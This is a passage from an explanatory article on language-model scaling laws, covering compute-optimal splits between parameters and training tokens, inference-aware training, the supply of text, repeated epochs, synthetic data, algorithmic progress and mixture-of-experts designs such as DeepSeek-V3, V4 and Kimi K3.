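| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.992 |

GPT-3's data term is more than twice its size term, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. In the new split, the two terms are nearly equal. The formula's best split for this budget is 53 billion parameters with 19 tokens per parameter, so rounding to 20 adds almost nothing to the predicted loss.

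The loss falls by 0.016, which cuts perplexity by 1.6 percent. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even this small improvement is equivalent to a large increase in compute. By the same formula, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens would match GPT-3's loss with about 60 percent of its training compute, and would need less than a quarter of the computation per token to run.

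The actual advantage may be larger. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, but the measured gap on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 0.079. Changes in training method, and possible overlap between the articles and Chinchilla's training data, could explain part of the discrepancy. The formula may also be less reliable for models trained on as little text per parameter as GPT-3 and Gopher. The losses in the table assume DeepMind's tokenizer and text, so only the difference between the rows is informative about GPT-3.

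### Why the 2020 study gave a different answer

The DeepMind team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, because small adjustments at the end reduce the loss further. Kaplan's team planned every run for 131 billion tokens and measured the loss along the way. After 5 billion tokens, the adjustments were therefore still large, and the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. DeepMind also pointed out that many of the models in Kaplan's 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters.

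Later experiments found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference to the best split. The 2020 study's use of small models did matter, mainly because Kaplan and colleagues left the token table out of their parameter counts. Pearce and Song examined this omission in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, the parameters in its layers increase with the cube of its width, but the table grows only in proportion to the width. They estimate that the table is nearly five times as large as the rest of a model with 1 million other parameters, about equal to the rest at 10 million, and only 5 percent as large at 1 billion.

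The 2020 study left the embedding table out of its parameter count. The table makes up a larger share of small models, so the counted parameters grew faster than the total, and the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it did. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, left out the table and simulated the range of sizes in the 2020 study. The best size then grew as C^0.74 with DeepMind's constants and as C^0.78 with the refitted ones, where C is training compute, compared with the C^0.73 recommended in 2020.

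They checked this on real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the table gave 0.74. When they counted every parameter and changed only the learning-rate schedule, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49, as long as they tuned the learning rate for each model. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) also found equal growth with the table counted and an exponent of 0.74 without it, in transformers with only two layers.

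Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then correct it one step at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change. The changes are cumulative, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

| Change | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
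|---|---|---|
| Set-up like that of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then adjusted the figure for the effects of very large batches. The 2020 models probably used the same weights for the token table and the final layer, which scores every token, so leaving out the table also left out that layer's computation. This excluded about a tenth of the computation in the larger models and about nine tenths in the smallest.

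Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 rounds, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. The ideal run for a small model was often shorter than that, so small models had to train for too long to get past the warm-up. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of text for small budgets, which made that amount seem to grow slowly as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters in the model.

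The last change was to tune the batch size and learning rate for each model. At half a million tokens per batch, a small model on a small budget gets only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. With this tuning, the exponent came out at one half. The law fitted to these small runs also predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's compute to within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size. The learning rate stayed constant during each run, so lowering it during training cannot be essential to the DeepMind result, although doing so does reduce the loss, and by more in larger runs.

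All three faults shrink as models grow. Kaplan's team measured its own experiments accurately, but the trend it found in small models did not hold for models a hundred times larger. Porian and colleagues also worked at about the scale of the 2020 study, so DeepMind's results are still the strongest evidence for the corrected rule at large scale.

### How the rule stands in 2026

DeepMind's parameter counts were also somewhat unclear. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models in the Chinchilla study from their published layer counts and widths. The standard calculation gave a different size from the reported one for every model, by 7 percent on average and up to 15 percent. They refitted the scaling formula using three parameter counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter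 each time.

They then deliberately distorted the counts to see how large an error would change the conclusion. Multiplying every count by the same number shifts the best ratio, but the ratio still stays constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model makes the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting it makes the ratio fall. Subtracting is similar to the 2020 mistake of leaving out the token table, which is a large share of a small model's parameters and a tiny share of a big one's. These tests show that the rule follows from DeepMind's data even if the counts are somewhat off, but not whether it holds for other training text or methods.

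The formula itself has a weakness that better counting cannot fix. Adding a size term to a data term assumes that extra parameters help equally however much text the model has read. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 runs from a set called Farseer, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The assumption failed across the whole set: extra parameters helped more when the model had more text. The researchers, who work at Meta, proposed raising the sum to a power k:

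L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the Farseer runs and on 134 runs of Meta's own, k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

The Chinchilla formula predicts loss well unless a model has far too much or far too little text for its size. On Farseer models larger than any used in the fit, its average error was 1.5 percent, against 0.5 percent for the new formula. On Meta's data, for runs beyond the fitted range in both size and text, its error was 5.2 percent, against 0.7 percent. An error of 2 percent in a loss of 2 is 0.04, more than twice the difference in loss between the two ways of splitting GPT-3's training budget. However, the new formula was barely more accurate than the old one on the largest Farseer runs, and the two were about equally accurate on DeepMind's original data, where k was 0.77.

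The new formula changes the recommended budget split, but not in a consistent direction. The power k doesn't itself affect the best split, because the split that minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes that sum raised to a power. But fitting k changes the other constants, which do affect it. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, and the new one gives 20 to 40. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on the Farseer runs but rises on Meta's own runs. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design, and that batch size and learning rate can also shift it.

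The fitted value of E also depends on the formula. On the Farseer data, it was 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with the new one. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they don't show how low it can go. Reading E as the true unpredictability of human writing is therefore risky.

Barkeshli and colleagues would drop the Chinchilla formula because it has little theoretical basis. They trained a small neural network to predict loss from model size (N) and amount of data (D), using most of the runs recovered from DeepMind's chart, and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error was little more than half that of the formula. One reason is that the formula uses a single exponent for data, while separate fits for each model size gave exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6.

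However, such a network has no terms to interpret and gives no condition like the one derived above. Their test also used runs picked at random from within the measured range, but a developer planning a larger model needs predictions outside that range. Still, the best split the network found was close to the old one. Parameters grew as C^0.48 and tokens as C^0.50, so on DeepMind's data near-equal growth does not depend on the formula.

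The best split may depend on the training method. In some of their experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues set the starting parameters and learning rates according to the width of the network, a technique called maximal update parameterization. The best model size then grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of text as C^0.58, where C is training compute, so the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute. They call this evidence preliminary because the models had only two or four layers.

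## Why do later models use more text per parameter, and is there enough text?

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But a developer trains a model once and then runs it for months or years, and each token it processes or generates takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Running a popular model can take more compute than training it did. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule calls for, which uses up the limited supply of human-written text faster.

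### Adding the cost of use

Meta made this argument in February 2023, when it released models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) points out that DeepMind's objective "disregards the inference budget". DeepMind's rule called for about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters.

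Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimize the compute for training and use together:

6ND + 2NQ

Q is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. With the Chinchilla formula for loss, the total is lowest where

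αA/N^α = (1 + Q/3D) × βB/D^β

If nobody uses the model, Q is zero and this reduces to the Chinchilla condition. If users run three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, the bracket equals 2. The best model then has a size term about twice its data term, so it is smaller and trained on more text than under the Chinchilla condition.

Suppose a developer wants a model that matches the loss of one with 30 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens, and expects it to process 5 trillion tokens for users. By DeepMind's original constants, a model with 16.4 billion parameters reaches the same loss after training on 3.27 trillion tokens.

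| | Larger model | Smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 199 |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 2.81 × 10²³ | 3.22 × 10²³ |
| Inference compute, 2NQ (FLOP) | 3.00 × 10²³ | 1.64 × 10²³ |
| Total (FLOP) | 5.81 × 10²³ | 4.86 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 15 percent more compute to train, 45 percent less to run and 16 percent less overall. It saves 27 billion FLOP on every token it processes, so the savings offset the extra training compute after 1.5 trillion tokens.

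The larger model in this example already has 52 tokens per parameter because the original constants overstate the value of extra text, an error that Epoch AI's researchers later corrected. The argument still holds with the corrected constants. Training a model to the 30-billion-parameter model's loss then takes the least compute with 48 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens. Training and running the model takes the least compute with about 24 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens, or 91 per parameter, which cuts the total by nearly a quarter.

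Counting FLOP probably understates the advantage of small models. Chips typically reach 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed in training but can fall to about 1 percent when they generate text one token at a time. When Sardana and colleagues priced the same 5 trillion tokens at 2023 rental rates, the cheapest model was smaller still, with 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, or about 1,400 per parameter. The cost fell from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

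These estimates assume that small models keep learning at such high ratios, but DeepMind had run almost no experiments above 100 tokens per parameter. One researcher had suggested that a model below about 30 percent of the Chinchilla size could never catch up, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling in every model, even the smallest at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the larger ones were trained on at most 1,000. But it fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and no version of the formula fitted the longest runs well. The savings at the highest ratios are therefore likely to be smaller than estimated.

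### How the ratio has changed

Developers moved in the direction this argument recommends, mostly with their small models. The Llama figures in the table come from Sardana and colleagues, except for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose token count comes from *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of models' energy use. *TinyLlama* (2024) describes a model trained on up to three passes through about a trillion tokens, so the table counts 3 trillion.

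| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
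| TinyLlama | 2024 | 1.1 billion | up to 3 trillion, with repeats | up to 2,700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 15, or 480 per active parameter |

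Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts, so its ratio per active parameter is the one to compare with the other models.

Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3 on about the same amount of text, so the text per parameter falls as the model grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the smaller ones as trading training compute for more efficient inference. That trade is much harder to make for the 405-billion-parameter model, which already took almost fifty times the training compute of the largest Llama 2. At the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio, it would also have needed about 760 trillion tokens, which may be more than the searchable web contains.

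### How much text is there?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024 if they followed the Chinchilla rule and models kept growing. In June 2024, they moved the date to about 2028.

The revised estimate starts from Google's index, which the team put at roughly 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. The team separately used the number of internet users and how much they write to estimate all the text people have put online, including on private platforms and in messages.

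| Stock | Estimate (tokens) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

Much of this text is of poor quality. Based on filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting a model. They also thought that training on the good text several times could make it worth up to five times its length. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

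The largest known datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. To project demand, the team averaged that trend with the amount of text the Chinchilla rule would call for as compute grows. Demand reaches the supply of text in 2028 in the median projection, and between 2026 and 2032 in most. By then a single training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 160,000 times as much as GPT-3 took. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the date comes about a year earlier.

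We have now reached the early end of that range. The 2025 open models in the table used 11 and 15.5 trillion tokens, while the trend would have put that year's largest datasets at about 24 trillion. This suggests slower growth than the forecast assumed, but the developers of the leading commercial models probably have the largest datasets, and they don't publish their figures. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, say that good text is short but raw text is still abundant, and that developers now filter harder and train on carefully chosen subsets more than once. Good text is much scarcer in mathematics, code and smaller languages.

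Other human sources would not change the date much. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text from private platforms and messaging apps could delay it by a year and a half, but using people's messages would violate their privacy, and competing companies hold the text. Paying people to write is also impractical, since ten million people typing full-time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can instead train on existing text more than once or have models write more.

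### Reading the same text again

Most early large language models were trained on nearly all their text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much models gain from further full passes through the same text, called epochs. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and compared models that had the same size and total training tokens but different amounts of unique text. When the largest model was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than when it was trained on 178 billion tokens for one.

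To predict the effect, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and 15 is a constant fitted to the runs. Four passes over the same text are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times as much, however many passes are made.

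In the formula, each extra pass over the text helps less than the one before but never hurts. In real runs, too many passes cause overfitting, in which the model starts to memorize its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models that made 44 passes, and excluded most overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

Lovelace and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a charge for overfitting:

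P × R × N/U

P is a constant that depends on the training method. The charge grows with each repeat and with the size of the model, and it shrinks as the unique text increases. They fitted this term and more flexible versions to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, then tested the most flexible version by training the models that competing formulas recommended. This is the result for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

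| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With half the budget, the Chinchilla formula's choice had reached a perplexity of 19.0, so doubling the compute made that model worse.

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised nearly the opposite, using extra compute for more passes over the same text rather than for a larger model. Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to the constants in the scaling laws. The 2023 study took its base constants from DeepMind's runs, but those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the study's own single-pass results. Constants fitted to those results explained 99 percent, and with them the two analyses agreed.

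In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly. For each of five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, they trained on fresh text to get a reference curve. They then read off how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run with repeats. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about this many passes:

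2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D includes the repeated tokens. The formula gives 5.5 passes over the data at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 10 at 300, the highest ratio tested. Small models trained for cheap inference have the highest ratios, so they should tolerate repetition best.

These measurements also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms large models more than small ones. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in step with the model's size, the best number hardly changed. Repeating each portion several times in a row, instead of repeating the whole collection, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Overfitting elsewhere in their experiments typically raised it by only a small fraction of that amount.

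How much text to use per parameter also depends on what text costs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a formula that treats unique tokens and total tokens as separate quantities, so a developer can put a price on each. If text is free, the formula gives the Chinchilla split. As text becomes more expensive, the best choice shifts toward a smaller collection and more passes over it.

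### If compute were unlimited

Those experiments mostly used standard training settings. Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They started with 200 million tokens of web text, for which the Chinchilla rule suggests a model with 10 million parameters. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the text improved results up to a point, then made them worse.

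The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing by shrinking every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. The usual value is 0.1, but 3.2 worked best for the largest models. Loss then kept falling as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size Chinchilla's rule recommends for the text available. Lovelace and colleagues later found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cuts the extra loss from overfitting by about 70 percent. However, it also raises the loss of a model that reads its text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute.

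Kim's team got a further gain by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model appears to pick up somewhat different patterns. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard method would reach with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size raises the figure to 5.17 times, though that estimate depends on several fitted curves, each building on the last.

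Running several models for every token takes a lot of compute, which defeats the purpose of training small ones. The team therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of the new and original text. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

The main doubt is whether the advantage holds at larger scale, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 75,000 times as much text as the 200 million tokens used here. The advantage held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the largest amount tested. It also appeared in a more practical test, which continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one model trained on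 the full 73 billion with the original settings. On the 4 billion tokens, a single model scored 30.6 percent with the original settings and 35.8 percent with smaller batches and repeated passes, so about half of the gain came from those changes and half from the ensemble.

### Text written by models

Models can produce text much faster than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

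Training on model-generated text carries a risk called model collapse. A model's output is a sample of what it learned, and samples can miss rare things. If a kind of sentence makes up one in a million, a sample of a million sentences has a 37 percent chance of containing none. In that case, a second model trained only on the sample cannot learn that kind of sentence, and neither can a third trained only on the second's output. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated training on model output makes the text increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Other groups found diminishing or negative returns.

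The worst case is when each generation of synthetic text replaces the data before it. Developers can keep the human writing, though, and several studies responding to this work found that mixing the two reduces the damage. The best known, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, suggested that self-generated text can even help in some circumstances. Kim and colleagues objected that its comparisons did not use equal amounts of data or compute.

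Their own experiment limits human text more strictly. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, had it write new text without any prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and synthetic text together. The second model clearly outperformed the first, and its loss was about equal to their estimated limit for a single, infinitely large model trained on the real text alone.

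This gain is surprising because the teacher had learned only from those same 200 million tokens. One theory is that the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from the real text, so it behaves like a small ensemble. If so, synthetic text of this kind helps a model get more out of human writing but adds no facts that the writing lacks. The experiment covered only one generation of synthetic text, while the strongest evidence of collapse comes from many successive generations. It therefore supports keeping human text in the mixture but provides little evidence about a web that gradually fills with unlabeled model output.

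Synthetic data can add something new when a program can check it. The checker can discard wrong proofs and code that fails its tests, and what remains may include solutions no person has written down. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. For this reason, Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage, but left open whether the success would carry over to ordinary prose, where no program can reliably tell a good passage from a bad one.

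## What besides size makes models better for the same compute?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can also improve the design of the network, the training procedure or the choice of text. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the fall in compute needed to reach a given performance. If last year's method took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and this year's takes 5 × 10²³, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The definition covers everything except the amount of compute, so better training text counts too.

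### How fast the required compute has fallen

The best-known estimate covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 models on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Tree Bank, and found everything they needed (loss, date, size and amount of text) for 231 of them. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which an effective size and an effective amount of text replace N and D. Both grow every year, even if the real quantities don't:

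N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are fitted constants. Because compute is 6ND, the growth rates of effective size and effective text add. If better methods doubled effective size every 12 months and effective text every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold saving each year. They extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale contributed more. In a separate breakdown of the improvement between pairs of models, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent and algorithms for the rest.

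They could also estimate the gains from two of the changes. Replacing the 2020 advice on model size with Chinchilla's split between model size and training data cut the compute needed by the largest models by a factor of 2 to 4. Switching from earlier designs to the transformer was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, though the estimate ranges from 3 to 46.

The 22,000 figure is much less certain than the yearly rate because it comes from compounding that rate over nine years, and the data don't include a gain of even 10,000 times. The method also doesn't separate gains that came from models learning more from the same text and gains that came from better text, and it covers only pre-training.

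Two other estimates of the yearly rate are close to it, and both are listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3 times a year from the prices of open models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher rate, 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the models that reached each benchmark score with the least compute so far, and it includes post-training. It therefore describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is a different quantity from the one Ho's team measured.

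### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layers of an ordinary, or dense, transformer with sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without more computation per token.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a well-documented example in December 2024. Its model DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 256 routed experts and one shared expert. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers handles a token in four steps:

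1. A component called the router holds one learned vector for each routed expert. It forms the dot product of the token's vector with each of these and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the 8 experts with the highest scores and skips the other 248.
3. It divides each of the 8 scores by their total, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
4. The token goes through those 8 experts, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights. It then adds the output of the shared expert, which every token uses.

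Suppose a layer had only four experts and sent each token to the two with the highest scores. A token with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would go to the first two experts, with weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its real task. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the choice in step 2. After every round of training, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises that of underused ones. In the example, if the second expert's bonus had fallen to −0.2 and the third's had risen to +0.2, their selection scores would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the third expert would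 get the token. Its weight would still come from its original score of 0.3, giving 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. The model scored 46.3 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 40.2 percent under the penalty method, but its MMLU score was lower, at 67.2 compared with 68.3. DeepSeek-V3 still uses a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

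For DeepSeek-V3's training compute, N is the 37 billion parameters that each token uses, and D is 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times too high. The number of training tokens per parameter changes by the same factor, from 22 when all parameters are counted to 400 when only active ones are.

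Meta's Llama 3 405B makes a good comparison, because it is dense and trained on almost the same amount of text, 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek ran both base models through its own tests:

| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Loss on the Pile, a mixed text collection (bits per byte) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
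| MMLU (exam questions, % correct) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MATH (competition problems, % correct) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs, % correct) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| RACE, high school (English exams, % correct) | 56.8 | 51.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of the compute, yet it predicted text almost as well and did much better on mathematics and code. These results did not come entirely from its mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek had also increased the share of mathematics and code in the training text and trained the model to predict the token after next, using an extra module that can be removed after training. On the 229-billion-parameter test model, that extra task barely changed the loss but raised the HumanEval coding score from 44.5 to 53.7 percent.

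Pre-training took 2.66 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.3 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, nearly three times the peak speed of the V100 chips OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### What changed in 2026

DeepSeek's next generation comes in two sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives these figures, to which the table adds training compute by the same formula:

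| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash has about a third of the active parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2, an updated V3, but its base model scored higher on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 tests. It scored lower on some mathematics and programming tests, including MATH (57.4 against 60.5). DeepSeek attributes the overall gain to changes in design, data and training together.

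The total number of parameters still matters for remembering facts. On a version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 30 percent and the larger V4-Pro scored 55 percent. The gap was much smaller on MATH, where they scored 57 and 65 percent.

Some of the changes to routing are meant to keep training stable. The loss sometimes jumped during training, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. After a jump, training now resumes from a slightly earlier state and for a while chooses experts using parameters from several steps before. This breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the network. This routing adds about 20 percent to training time while it is on, but very little over the whole run. DeepSeek also caps certain values inside the experts. It says it doesn't fully understand why either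 measure works.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has pushed the design further. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, in which each token uses 16 of 896 routed experts. Sending a token's full vector to that many experts requires a lot of traffic between chips. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that K3 therefore gives the routed experts their own vector length, separate from the rest of the model's. K3 also drops DeepSeek's small fixed adjustments, whose size the developer has to choose. It instead calculates how to share tokens among experts directly from the spread of the router's scores, according to Moonshot's launch announcement (Kimi, 2026).

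Moonshot puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of its 2025 model, Kimi K2. The figure combines the effects of the routing changes, new attention designs, a new optimizer and better data, so readers can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

### Cheaper arithmetic, better updates and fewer trial runs

Training software usually stores most numbers in 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3 does most of its multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles a chip's speed and saves memory. The FLOP count stays the same, so this saving doesn't appear in 6ND.

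Because 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, one unusually large number can force the software to round all the others coarsely. DeepSeek limits this rounding error by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, and by adding up intermediate results in 32 bits. It also keeps a more precise master copy of the parameters, because single adjustments are often too small to register in 8 bits. In trials on two smaller models that trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. By the 2020 compute law, making up a difference of that size would take about 5 percent more compute, which is small compared with the gain from running up to twice as fast.

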